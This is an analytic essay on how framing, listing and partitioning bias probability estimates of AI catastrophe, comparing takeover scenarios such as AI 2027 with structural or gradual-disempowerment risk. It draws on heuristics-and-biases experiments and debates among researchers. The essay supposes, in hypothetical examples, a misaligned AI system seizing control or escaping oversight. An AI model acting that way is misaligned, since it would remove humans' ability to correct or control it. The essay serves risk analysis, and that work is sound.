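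An experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, suggests how large this error can be. People could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing red seven times running from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning was only 48% ($0.9^7$), compared with 50% for the single draw. Tversky and Kahneman thought people started from the chance of a single draw and adjusted it too little. Similarly, a reader who gives each of seven steps in a handover or a takeover a 90% chance may end up with an overall estimate closer to 90% than to 48%.

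Sometimes it isn't clear whether a structural argument describes a chain of steps or several separate paths. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence in the economy, in culture and in the state. Suppose each loss has a 50% chance and the three are independent. If a permanent loss of control requires all three, its chance is 12.5%. If any one is enough, its chance is 87.5%. They argue that the losses reinforce one another, which rules out independence, but a reader still needs to know whether keeping influence over the state, for example, would be enough to win back the rest. In the example above, two people could agree about everything that happens in each sphere and still give estimates that differ by a factor of seven, because they disagree about whether all three losses are needed or just one.

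### Ten ways to lose control

Someone who worries about structural risk may reply that no particular story matters much, because structural risk is disjunctive: it can come about by any one of several paths. AI might make governments strike first in a crisis. It might make states independent of their taxpayers, or an economy indifferent to households. Each path may be unlikely and the total still large. With ten independent paths at 3% each, the chance of at least one is

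$1-(1-0.03)^{10}\approx 26\%$

People tend to underestimate such totals. Bar-Hillel also offered a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which 10% of the marbles were red. The chance of winning was 52%, but most people preferred the single draw with a 50% chance. Their estimates seem to have stayed too close to 10%. If people who read about ten paths at 3% each do the same, they will estimate the total at only a little more than 3%. Tversky and Kahneman thought the same error leads people to underestimate the risk that a complex system such as a nuclear reactor will fail, since it can fail if any one of its many parts does.

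But 26% depends on independence, just as 4 in 100 billion did. The same ten paths, each with a 3% chance, can produce quite different totals:

| How the ten paths are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| No two can both happen | 30% |
| They are independent | 26% |
| All need a condition that has a 10% chance, and each then has a 30% chance | 9.7% |
| All ten happen together or none does | 3% |

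The condition in the third row might be AI that can replace most human work. Most structural paths to a permanent loss of control seem to need something like it, and their combined probability can't exceed the chance that it arrives. Anyone who thinks such AI is very likely can ignore this limit, but still needs another reason to give each path 3%.

A shared cause makes a chain more likely, because its steps tend to happen together, but it makes a set of separate paths less likely to yield at least one catastrophe, because the paths tend to fail together. Someone who defends *AI 2027* against Marcus's multiplication by appealing to the fast world can't consistently combine the probabilities of ten structural paths as though the paths were independent.

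Takeover also has many paths. A different company might build the system, thieves might steal and release it, or an army might find one weekend that its logistics software no longer takes orders. *AI 2027* is a chain because its authors chose to follow one path in detail. If an investigator adds up ten ways for institutions to slip out of human control and compares the total with one story about OpenBrain, structural risk gets a large advantage that comes entirely from the counting. (Dividing a risk into named parts can also change people's estimates when the arithmetic gives no reason for it, which is a separate problem.)

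The difference between chains and paths also affects what prevention can achieve. Preventing any one necessary step stops the whole chain, but closing one of ten independent paths only reduces the total probability from 26% to 24%. A takeover scenario can therefore make prevention look easier than it is if the reader forgets the other routes. For example, stopping OpenBrain does nothing about the thieves. A long list of structural paths can make prevention look hopeless even if most of them depend on one condition that people could still control.

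### Which way each error pushes

These errors follow from how someone presents or analyses a risk, so either kind of risk can suffer from any of them:

| Error | Effect on takeover | Effect on structural risk |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a chain by how well its steps fit together | Inflates a scenario such as *AI 2027* | Inflates a handover story in which every step has a reason |
| Giving each step a low or middling value without assuming the earlier ones | Usually deflates it, as in Marcus's calculation | Usually deflates it, if a critic treats the seven conditions the same way |
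| Treating one story as the only route | Deflates the total | Deflates the total |
| Judging many paths by the chance of a typical one | Deflates the total | Deflates the total |
| Adding up paths as if they were independent when they share a cause | Inflates the total | Inflates the total |

Takeover is more often presented as a single dated story, and structural risk as a broad claim with many possible routes. A trusting reader is likely to overrate the takeover story, while a sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of its steps is likely to underrate takeover as a whole. A reader who judges structural risk by how plausible one typical route feels will underrate it, and an advocate who adds up a long list of routes will overrate it. Two careful people can therefore rank the risks in opposite orders if each corrects only the error that bothers them. Suppose both give a 10% chance to takeover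 by any route and 10% to structural catastrophe by any route, but only 0.1% each to a particular dated takeover and a particular seven-step handover. One compares the dated takeover with structural risk as a whole and finds structural risk a hundred times larger. The other compares takeover as a whole with the seven-step handover and finds takeover a hundred times larger.

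## How dividing up the risks changes the estimates

A list of AI dangers usually ends with a residual category, "other", for everything not named. The handover scenario falls there if the list names takeover, misuse and accidents, and takeover falls there if the list names harm to the economy, culture and the state. Psychologists have found that when a danger loses its own entry, people mostly don't move its probability to "other". The choice of entries therefore changes their estimates, though in principle it shouldn't, because the list still covers the same dangers.

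### A car that won't start

Engineers use a chart called a fault tree to trace a failure back to its possible causes. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches, each listing specific faults, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many of the delays came from each branch.

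Two other groups of students saw pruned trees with three of the named branches missing. Everyone read in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities. Slovic and colleagues report the average answers:

| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | Starting, ignition and mischief removed (29 people) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | |
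| Starting system | 19.5% | | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | |
| Mischief | 5.1% | | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

People who saw the full tree attributed a combined 39% of failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief. When those branches were missing, the share assigned to "all other problems" rose by only about 6 percentage points, and the rest of the 39% went to the remaining branches. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43%, although people had no new information about batteries.

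Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen mechanics saw the full tree and gave "all other problems" 6.0%. Sixteen saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches and gave it 21.5%, when it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which slightly understates the difference. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", while students with the same pruned tree moved 16%. The groups of mechanics were very small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also found that people who knew more about a subject still made the error, but to a lesser degree.

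These experiments test whether estimates stay the same when the same possibilities are divided up differently. They don't test accuracy, so all the estimates could be wrong. The 46.8% is correct only if the people who saw the full tree were correct, and they may have overestimated mischief because it had its own branch.

If the result carries over to AI, a reader whose list names takeover and leaves structural risk under "other" will give takeover too large a share of the danger, compared with a reader whose list names both. A list that names several structural risks and leaves out takeover will have the opposite effect. (Whether "everything else" can count as a hypothesis at all is a separate, logical question.)

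In a further study, people who saw a fault tree with branches removed also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. A danger can therefore be assigned a larger share of the total risk and still be judged less likely. Suppose a reader with a full list gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance and attributes 40% of that to takeover, which makes takeover 4% likely. If the list omitted the structural risks, the same reader might give catastrophe a 7% chance and attribute 55% of that to takeover, which makes takeover about 3.9% likely. An advocate who leaves out a competing danger may make the danger they want to emphasize seem slightly less likely.

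### Why the missing share doesn't move

The simplest explanation is availability, since people don't think of causes the tree doesn't show. Two other explanations would make the answers more reasonable. The categories may be ambiguous, so that without a branch for the starting system, a participant might count a corroded starter cable as a battery problem. The tree may also seem credible, so that a participant might trust whoever drew it to include the main causes and conclude that anything missing must be rare.

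Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately observed how people thought up causes and sorted them into categories. Availability was a general threat to people's estimates, and ambiguity added to the error when a tree's designer couldn't remove it. Credibility explained none of the error, although participants had clear ideas about what a credible tree should contain.

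Credibility may matter more for AI, because a reader has better reason to trust a list from a well-known research institute than a participant has to trust a cover story. A reader who lowers their estimate of structural risk is responding sensibly if the institute's experts left it out because they think it improbable, but is inferring too much if they left it out because they don't work on it, which is why Shah and colleagues omitted it.

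Ambiguity is probably a bigger problem for AI than for cars. A takeover that grows out of a long handover could count as either kind of risk. Readers might put it under structural risk if the list has that entry, and would put it under takeover if it doesn't, without having forgotten any risk in either case. So if takeover's share rises when the structural entry is removed, part of the rise may come from mixed cases, and an investigator shouldn't count that part as bias.

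If people overlook causes that aren't listed, asking them to think of more causes might help. Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo tested this in 1988 with managers in the hospitality industry. When branches were missing, these managers also assigned too little probability to "all other" causes. Having them think of further causes themselves partly corrected this.

This remedy can backfire with people who know less. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people asked to list more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people asked to list fewer. The longer task felt harder, and they seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. Later experiments found this effect mainly among people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled. An economist who tries to list eight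 ways for people to lose influence over institutions may therefore raise their estimate of structural risk, while someone new to the subject may get stuck after three and lower theirs.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general explanation for such results. Tversky and Koehler argued that people judge the description of an event rather than the event itself, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description brings some evidence to mind, and the strength of that evidence is its support, $s$. If $A$ and $B$ describe two possibilities that can't both be true, the judged probability of $A$ rather than $B$ is

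$P(A,B)=\dfrac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$

With only two possibilities, the two judgements always add up to 100%, because $P(B,A)$ has the same denominator. But the estimates can change when a description is unpacked, meaning that a list of the ways the event could happen replaces a general description. The list can bring to mind evidence that the general description didn't, which raises the event's support. Unpacking $A$ therefore raises its judged probability, and unpacking $B$ lowers it. For the same reason, when people judge the parts of an event separately, their estimates tend to add up to more than their estimate for the whole, which Tversky and Koehler call subadditivity.

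In an invented example, a reader assigns a support of 2 to "structural catastrophe" and 18 to "everything else", so the reader's estimate is $2/(2+18)$, or 10%. A writer then replaces "structural catastrophe" with "a permanent loss of human control through the economy, through culture or through the state". If these are the only three paths, both descriptions cover the same futures. But naming the paths brings more to mind and raises the total support to 4, so the estimate becomes $4/(4+18)$, or about 18%.

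The writer could also have unpacked "everything else" into takeover, terrorism with AI-designed weapons, effective regulation, slow technical progress and so on. If that doubled its support to 36, the estimate would be $4/(4+36)$, which is 10% again. The increase came from unpacking only one side. A writer who describes ten routes to takeover but mentions "societal risks" in a single line gives takeover the same advantage.

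Adding detail to a story can only make it less probable, but unpacking a general description produces a list of alternatives joined by "or", so a complete list covers as much as the description did. A reader who goes from 10% to 18% after seeing three structural paths has been inconsistent, but the 18% may be the better estimate, because the reader may not have considered before that people could lose influence through culture.

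Tversky and Koehler found that subadditivity was weaker when people judged frequencies than when they judged probabilities. Forecasters can ask how many of 100 cars fail because of the battery, but there is only one human civilisation that people could lose control of. An investigator could instead ask people to imagine 100 possible futures and count those that end in a handover. It is uncertain whether this would help, because people would still have to decide how common each kind of imagined future is.

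### When a list lowers the estimate

Listing examples can also have the opposite effect. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that unpacking an event into untypical examples can make it seem less likely. People asked to estimate the chance of death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" gave lower answers than people asked about death from disease. The list seems to have made them think about liver failure instead of cancer and heart attacks, which kill far more people. A writer who illustrates structural risk with AI judges, AI priests "or any other social change" might therefore make it seem less likely than a writer who gives no examples. A list that began with hacked farm machinery might do the same for takeover.

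Adding probabilities to a list can also make the total seem smaller. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, recruited 390 people online and told all of them that everyone had a 58% chance of getting a flea bite that caused a new bacterial infection. Some read that one kind of flea spread it. Others read the names of seven kinds of flea. The rest read the same seven names with a probability for each, such as 8%, and these added up to 58%. Participants then rated how likely people were to get the infection on a slider with no numbers on it, which Karmarkar and Kupor converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The averages are for the 376 people who later remembered which animal was responsible:

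| What people read, besides the 58% total | Average rating |
|---|---|
| One kind of flea | 56.2 |
| Seven kinds of flea | 61.1 |
| Seven kinds of flea, each with its own probability | 47.9 |

Naming the seven fleas raised the rating, as support theory predicts, but also stating the probabilities lowered it by about 13 points. Karmarkar and Kupor think that small probabilities make people consider why something might not happen, and that people then combine their impressions in a way closer to averaging than adding.

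In another of their experiments, people rated a medicine's risk of causing headaches. Some read that it caused headaches in 70% of people by interacting with a protein. Others read that it did so in 70% through one protein and in a further 0.001% through another, which made the total risk very slightly higher. The second group rated the risk lower, at 6.92 compared with 7.52 on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect also occurred when neither probability was tiny. Splitting an 86% chance of an allergic reaction into 46% for one pollen and 40% for another lowered the average rating from 77 to 70 out of 100.

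The ratings are better evidence of how likely the infection felt, so 47.9 shouldn't be read as the probability that people believed. They had all just read that the probability was 58%, and the slider had no numbers. The feeling can still matter, because Karmarkar and Kupor found in further experiments that the effect could change what information people looked for and what they decided.

This complicates the argument that structural AI risk is large because it has many paths. Naming ten paths may make the total seem larger, but writing 3% beside each may make it seem smaller. The same would happen with ten routes to takeover. Readers of AI reports often have to work out the total themselves, and Bar-Hillel's marble experiment suggests that they will estimate it too low. In the flea experiment, people made the error even after seeing the correct total.

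### The pull towards equal shares

The experiments with cars and fleas changed both how much a reader had to think about and how many separate items there were. The number of items matters even if nobody forgets anything. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes an experiment by Fox and Clemen on which business school would come top of the next Business Week ranking. People didn't think a school other than Wharton was any more likely to win when the question mentioned Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford as examples, presumably because they had already thought of them. But when people judged each of those schools on a separate line, the total rose. Fischhoff and colleagues had seen something similar with cars, where adding detail to a branch made little difference but splitting it into two branches made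 it seem more important.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start by giving each of the $n$ categories on a list a probability of $1/n$, then adjust too little for what they know. The estimates therefore depend on the number of categories, an effect called partition dependence.

In one study, members of the Decision Analysis Society, who help people make such judgements professionally, estimated how many members the society would have in five years. Half of them saw one category for more than 1,000 members and four for smaller numbers. The other half saw four categories for more than 1,000 and one for smaller numbers. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second. Availability doesn't easily explain this difference, because nobody would forget that "more than 1,000" includes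 numbers such as 1,300.

The experts might have taken the categories as a hint about what size the researchers expected. Another study by Fox and Clemen dealt with this problem. Business students estimated where two stock indexes, the American NASDAQ and one in Jakarta, would close at the end of the year. One set of ranges had three categories for values up to 4,000, and the other had one. The last digit of each student's own telephone number decided which index went with which set, so the students could see that the ranges contained no information. The median probabilities of a value up to 4,000 were:

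| Index | As one of four categories | As three of four categories |
|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ | 25% | 50% |
| Jakarta | 25% | 75% |

The students rated their knowledge of the Jakarta index at 0 out of 10, and their median answers exactly matched equal chances for every category. They rated their knowledge of the NASDAQ at 7, but the number of categories still had half as much effect on their answers as it did for the Jakarta index.

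*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes such a judgement as a mixture of what the evidence supports and a prior belief in equal chances. In a simple version, a person believes that a risk accounts for a share $b$ of the danger, and the risk fills $k$ of the $n$ categories on a list. The judged share is then

$\lambda\,\dfrac{k}{n}+(1-\lambda)\,b$

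where $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull towards equal shares, from 0 (no pull) to 1 (the person only counts categories).

Suppose a forecaster who believes that structural risk accounts for 10% of the danger is asked how an AI catastrophe would come about. If the investigator uses the four categories from Shah and colleagues (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks), an even split would give structural risk 25%. If $\lambda$, the weight on the even split, is one half, the forecaster's answer will be $0.5\times25\%+0.5\times10\%$, or 17.5%. Another investigator uses eight categories, five of them structural (the economy, culture, the state, an arms race and the loss of human skills). With the same belief, the forecaster's total for those five will be $0.5\times62.5\%+0.5\times10\%$, or about 36%.

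The stock and membership figures give a rough idea of how strong the pull might be. Dividing the change in the median answer by the change in $k/n$ gives a $\lambda$ of 0.25 for the decision analysts, 0.5 for students judging the NASDAQ and 1 for students judging Jakarta. With a belief of 10%, these values produce quite different answers:

| Strength of the pull | Structural risk as one of four categories | Structural risk as five of eight |
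|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 17.5% | 36% |
| 1 | 25% | 62.5% |

It isn't obvious which row fits people who work on AI. They have thought about the risks for years and may know the arguments as well as a decision analyst knows the society's membership. But the students who knew the NASDAQ had presumably seen its recent values, and no such figures exist for a permanent loss of control. Some researchers also have firm opinions that wouldn't change if the risks were divided differently. Their answers would have a $\lambda$ near 0, so they would be consistent but not necessarily accurate.

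### One question or several

The wording of a single question can also suggest how many possibilities there are. In an experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), some students estimated the chance that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week. This wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be the hottest day and that it won't, and the median answer was 30%. Others estimated the chance that the week's highest temperature would occur on Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities. Their median answer was 15%, close to one in seven.

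*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated several of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans and found partition dependence in most of the probability judgements, but it was weaker than before. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) reports that seven of the eleven effects went in the original direction but were smaller, and only one matched the original size. The original studies had only 20 to 53 people in each group that estimated a probability, so it isn't surprising that the first results were too large. Partitioning may similarly affect AI risk estimates less than the examples above suggest.

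If it exists, it affects the choice between a yes-or-no question and a list. "Will humanity gradually lose control to AI?" suggests two possible answers. With $\lambda$ at one half, someone who believes the chance is 10% would answer 30%. If the same outcome were one of eight possible futures on a list, they would answer about 11%. An investigator who asks about takeover in one format and gradual disempowerment in the other would find a large difference even if people thought the two equally likely. (Some surveys of opinion on AI risk may contain effects of this kind.)

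*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that when people give a range instead of a single probability, its lower and upper limits also depend on the number of categories. Letting people who are unsure how likely a catastrophe is answer "between 2% and 30%" therefore doesn't solve the problem, even though a range that wide could in principle allow for any way of dividing up the possibilities.

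### From shares to budgets

Fox and colleagues review evidence that people also lean towards equal amounts when they divide money among projects or company divisions. A foundation with programmes for misuse, accidents, takeover and structural risk might give each about a quarter of its budget. If it split structural risk into separate programmes for the economy and politics, structural risk might get two fifths.

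Dividing money equally among risks is easier to defend than assigning them equal probabilities. A foundation that doesn't know which risk is greatest may reasonably spread its grants, and the first grant in a neglected field may achieve more than the tenth in a crowded one. But these are reasons to spread money across fields of work, and they don't justify giving one field more because it is listed under two names.

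The evidence about choices is also less consistent than the evidence about probabilities. In Fox and Rottenstreich's original study, 23% of people took a risky option when its wording suggested two possibilities, compared with 11% when it suggested many. Ding and Feldman found no consistent support for this result. They also describe one successful and one failed attempt to repeat a study in which people spread their choices of sweets across several bowls.

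### How a list can confirm itself

When an author publishes a list of AI risks with a percentage beside each, the percentages may partly reflect how the author divided up the risks, even though they appear to show what experts think. In the example with eight categories, the forecaster believed that structural risk was 10% of the danger but answered 36%, so most of the published figure would come from the author's choice of categories.

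Later forecasters may then treat that figure as evidence. Suppose a new group reads that experts put structural risk at 36%, adopts this as its own belief, and fills in the same eight categories. With $\lambda$ still at one half, its answer will be about 49%. If a third group adopts 49%, it will answer 56%. The answers approach 62.5%, which is five divided by eight. With the list of four categories, they rise from 17.5% to 21% and then towards 25%. Two research communities that start with the same belief but use different lists could move steadily apart without either learning anything about AI.

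Real forecasters don't adopt published figures this completely, so the drift would be slower and would probably stop earlier. But a weaker drift is plausible because researchers choose their categories partly according to what they already study. People who study institutions can name many ways for institutions to fail, and people who study misaligned systems can name many ways for a system to escape. If each group asks its colleagues to estimate the risks on its own list, each may find that its subject accounts for most of the danger.

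A list with the same number of entries for takeover and structural risk would still bias the two estimates by pulling them towards each other. A forecaster who believes that structural risk is 10% of the danger and takeover is 90% would report 30% and 70% on a list with one entry for each. If the forecaster is right, this equal list produces a larger error than the list of four categories did.

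## The charge that structural risk is an unfalsifiable catch-all

Critics sometimes suspect that the list of structural risks could be extended indefinitely. If almost any way for society to go wrong with AI counts as structural, the category will look large whatever the evidence. Critics may mean that the category is elastic, that its descriptions are vague, or that the claim is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it. A claim can have one of these faults without the others. For example, "An AI system will rule every country in the year 3000" is neither elastic nor especially vague, but nobody alive today will be able to check it.

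### A perspective or a category

Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* because people were using the term for different ideas. They say structure is mainly a perspective that anyone can apply to any risk, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe first proposed. For example, researchers may build their reputations by publishing a language model that someone else uses to mass-produce misinformation. This is misuse, because the person spreading the misinformation means harm, but the reputational reward for publishing is also a structural cause. Clarke and Whittlestone conclude that if structure is only a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk is structural.

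A takeover can have structural causes too. Suppose a company cuts safety testing of a misaligned system from six months to six weeks to match a rival's launch date, and a government institute that has lost half its staff to AI companies approves the system without running it. The system then seizes control. People who agree about everything that happened will still classify it differently if some go by the last step and call it a takeover while others look at the earlier causes and call it structural.

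Suppose the chance of this catastrophe was 10%. It would have been 3% without the race between the companies, and 1% if the system's aims had been the ones its developers wanted. Ending the race would therefore have removed 70% of the risk, and fixing the aims would have removed 90%. These shares add up to 160% because the catastrophe usually needed both causes, so some of the risk is counted under both. An analyst can make the shares add up to 100% only by choosing how to split the overlap, and no evidence about AI would settle that choice.

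Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures. Here, ending the race would reduce the risk by 7 percentage points, and fixing the aims would reduce it by 9. They also allow people to define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, as long as they say so and accept that its boundaries are vague. In a later comment, one of them was less keen on this, because things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, often all at once, and it is unclear what "mostly incentives" would mean.

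The Google DeepMind definition is stricter, because it counts a harm as structural only if no change to a single person or system would have prevented it. The catastrophe in the example does not meet that condition. Both senses are usable, but an advocate can go wrong by switching between them, for example by using the loose sense to show that structural risk is enormous and then the strict sense to argue that fixing AI systems would do nothing about it.

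Krueger, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. The post mainly criticizes dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. Krueger thinks "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, while "misuse" suggests that someone malicious intended it. Krueger expects something in between, in which people who should know better accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves. Krueger points out that even Yudkowsky's stories of AI doom are full of races and of teams that talk themselves into cutting corners.

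The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time. He also wanted to keep a way to say that an AI system might kill everyone even though the people who switched it on didn't want that, because newcomers tend to assume that somebody must have wanted it. But he agreed that the two categories leave things out, such as a war in which AI systems fight on both sides and everyone dies in the crossfire. Rohin Shah, first author of the Google DeepMind paper, thought "structural" removes more blame than "accident" does. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas a structural problem sounds like nobody's fault.

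Krueger makes a good case against a list with only two entries, but a weaker one for calling "the large majority" of risk structural. If Yudkowsky's takeover stories count as structural because they contain a race, they also count as misalignment because they contain a system with unintended aims. By that standard, the large majority of risk could be both. Both categories can be stretched in this way, so a loose count of either can't show that it is larger than the other.

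### Too vague to assess

Scenarios can be vague even when the category they belong to is clearly defined. Gradual disempowerment seemed too abstract for Davidson to assess, and it became less convincing when Davidson tried concrete cases. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises this objection to each part of the argument. In the economy, for example, people may stop earning wages, but some will still own shares and land, so the income from AI will go to humans. If AI systems earn money themselves, governments can tax it. Davidson grants that very few people might end up with the wealth, but asks how humans would lose it altogether.

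Jan Kulveit gave examples in reply. English monarchs have had customs collectors since about the 13th century. At first the monarch had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects it in the King's name, but the King has no real say in what is collected or how it is spent. Humans might own the income from AI in the same nominal way. For culture, Kulveit argued that anonymous social media accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, influence American political debate and even the views of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer. Similarly, people could own nearly everything and still get their ideas from machines.

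Other readers could check these examples, and a commenter found a problem with the one about kings: English kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed after trying to overrule Parliament, and James II was deposed after he tried again. Later kings gave up their remaining power peacefully, but they knew what had happened to Charles and James. The commenter thought the closest AI equivalent would be a violent takeover in some countries, after which the others surrendered.

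The same commenter thought another part of the history gave Kulveit more support. Kings and aristocrats read witty commoners such as Voltaire, who argued against their privileges, and some were persuaded. But the court of Louis XVI put up with Voltaire partly because nobody so witty was writing for the other side. AI could give every side good writers, so even if groups that favoured human control ran only 1% of the AI systems producing content, their output might be about as engaging as everyone else's. Davidson added that humans would own the systems that produce culture, and that powerful people harmed by an idea tend to lose their power.

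Davidson also raised a difficulty about mutual reinforcement. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losing influence in the economy, culture or the state makes it easier to lose influence in the other two. Davidson asked why the three wouldn't reinforce one another in staying good, since they start out good. Some invented numbers show what is missing. Let people start with 100 points of influence, and suppose every point they lose leads to the loss of a further $r$ points somewhere else. An initial loss of 10 points then grows to

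$10\,(1+r+r^2+\dots)=\dfrac{10}{1-r}$

The loss stops at 20 points if $r$ is 0.5, but reaches 100 if $r$ is 0.9, leaving people with nothing. The arguments for mutual reinforcement are reasons to think that $r$ is above zero, but a catastrophe requires it to be high. Without some estimate of $r$, the mechanism is consistent with both a society that collapses and one that is disrupted but recovers.

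A co-author of the paper gave a more definite answer to Davidson's question about how the most powerful people could lose out. Each of them might knowingly accept a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes full control. The more people accept, the harder it is for the others to refuse, because anyone who wants long-term influence has to survive the short term. Leaders might also fail to cooperate because there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains. Davidson also thinks the most convincing versions of the scenario either need misaligned AI or leave a few humans in power. The co-author replied that today's systems are already misaligned.

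Another commenter had heard someone describe gradual disempowerment as "indefinite pessimism", because it is less specific about what will go wrong and therefore harder to rule out. A defender of the paper compared it to playing a chess master, where you can't predict the moves but can predict that you will lose. The analogy answers the complaint that nobody can describe the exact path, but it gives little reassurance to someone who doubts the predicted result. People are confident that a chess master will win because chess masters have beaten thousands of amateurs, and there is no similar record of civilisations facing AI.

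### Risky predictions

The demand that a theory be open to refutation comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Science*, Popper (1957) describes how, as a young man in Vienna, he compared Einstein's theory of gravity with the psychology of Freud and Adler. Einstein's theory implied that starlight would bend by a definite amount as it passed the Sun, and astronomers could have found during an eclipse that it didn't. Adler's theory seemed to explain everything. If one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another risks his life to save the child, an Adlerian can say that both felt inferior and needed to prove something.

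Popper concluded that confirmations are easy to find for nearly any theory if you look for them. In his view, a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that someone who didn't know the theory would have expected to be wrong. He also thought a theory is better the more outcomes it rules out.

By this standard, the prediction that "competition will push firms to use more AI" is a poor test of gradual disempowerment. It is probably true, but many people who don't expect a catastrophe also expect it, for ordinary commercial reasons. The prediction that "by 2035, none of the ten largest retailers will require a person to approve large purchases" is riskier, since most economists could easily imagine a retailer that kept the rule.

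Forecasts of structural risk also need deadlines. The claim "People will one day lose control for good" can never be refuted, because the day may still come. Adding "by 2045" would make it refutable, although not soon. Takeover forecasts need deadlines for the same reason.

### Everything else as a hypothesis

Popper thought of tests as attempts to refute a theory outright. Many philosophers of science now prefer to ask how much an observation should change a theory's probability. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$, Bayes's theorem gives

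$P(H\mid E)=\dfrac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)+P(E\mid \text{not }H)\,P(\text{not }H)}$

$P(E\mid\text{not }H)$, the probability of the evidence if $H$ is false, is hard to work out because "not $H$" includes every alternative, even those nobody has thought of. The philosopher Abner Shimony called the leftover alternatives the catch-all hypothesis.

The statistician George Barnard had raised the problem in a discussion with Leonard Savage published in 1962, part of which the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reprints. The probabilities of a set of hypotheses add up to one only if the set includes every hypothesis that might explain the data, and Barnard thought nobody could ever list them all. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, thought it was hopeless to ask how likely some evidence is on the catch-all, since the answer depends on theories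 that scientists haven't invented yet. Salmon's solution was to compare two theories that somebody has actually stated:

$\dfrac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\dfrac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}\times\dfrac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$

The comparison no longer depends on the catch-all, but it gives only the probability of one theory relative to the other, so both might still be very improbable.

If "structural risk" means any harm from AI that is neither an accident nor misuse, it is a catch-all in this sense. Nobody can say how likely a fall in wages would be given "everything else", so a fall in wages can't be evidence for or against structural risk. People also tend to underestimate residual categories, but this problem would remain even if they didn't. Gradual disempowerment is different because Kulveit and colleagues describe one specific possibility within the catch-all. A critic can compare it with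 a particular theory in which AI takes over or one in which people keep control.

Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn have proposed a rule for when this happens. When someone states a new theory, the old catch-all splits into the new theory and a smaller catch-all, and the ratios between the probabilities of the existing hypotheses stay the same. Suppose a forecaster gives takeover 6%, other catastrophes 10% and no catastrophe 84%. After reading *Gradual Disempowerment*, they might give the scenario it describes 4% and leave 6% for other catastrophes. "No catastrophe" is still 14 times as likely as takeover, because thinking of a new theory isn't evidence about either. Observations can then raise or lower the 4%, but the remaining catch-all is as hard to test as before.

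### What a vague theory risks

Suppose two theories predict how much influence people will have over their governments in twenty years, on a scale with ten levels. The vague theory gives each level a 10% chance. The sharp theory gives one level a 60% chance and each of the other nine about 4.4%.

| What happens | Vague theory | Sharp theory | Which theory gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level that the sharp theory favours | 10% | 60% | The sharp one, by 6 to 1 |
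| Any other level | 10% | 4.4% | The vague one, by 2.25 to 1 |

Someone who started out thinking the theories equally likely would then give the sharp theory a probability of 86% if it was right about the level, and 31% if it was wrong. No single result can favour the vague theory by much, but the theory is testable, and evidence for it can build up over time. If the theories made forecasts like these about three separate countries, and the sharp one was wrong every time, the evidence would favour the vague one by about 11 to 1.

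A third theory holds that human influence "will shift in complex and mutually reinforcing ways". It gives no probability to any level of influence, so there is no ratio to calculate. Whatever happens, its supporters can call it a complex shift. Evidence therefore can't count for or against the theory, and supporters who treat each new development as confirmation are claiming credit for predictions they never made.

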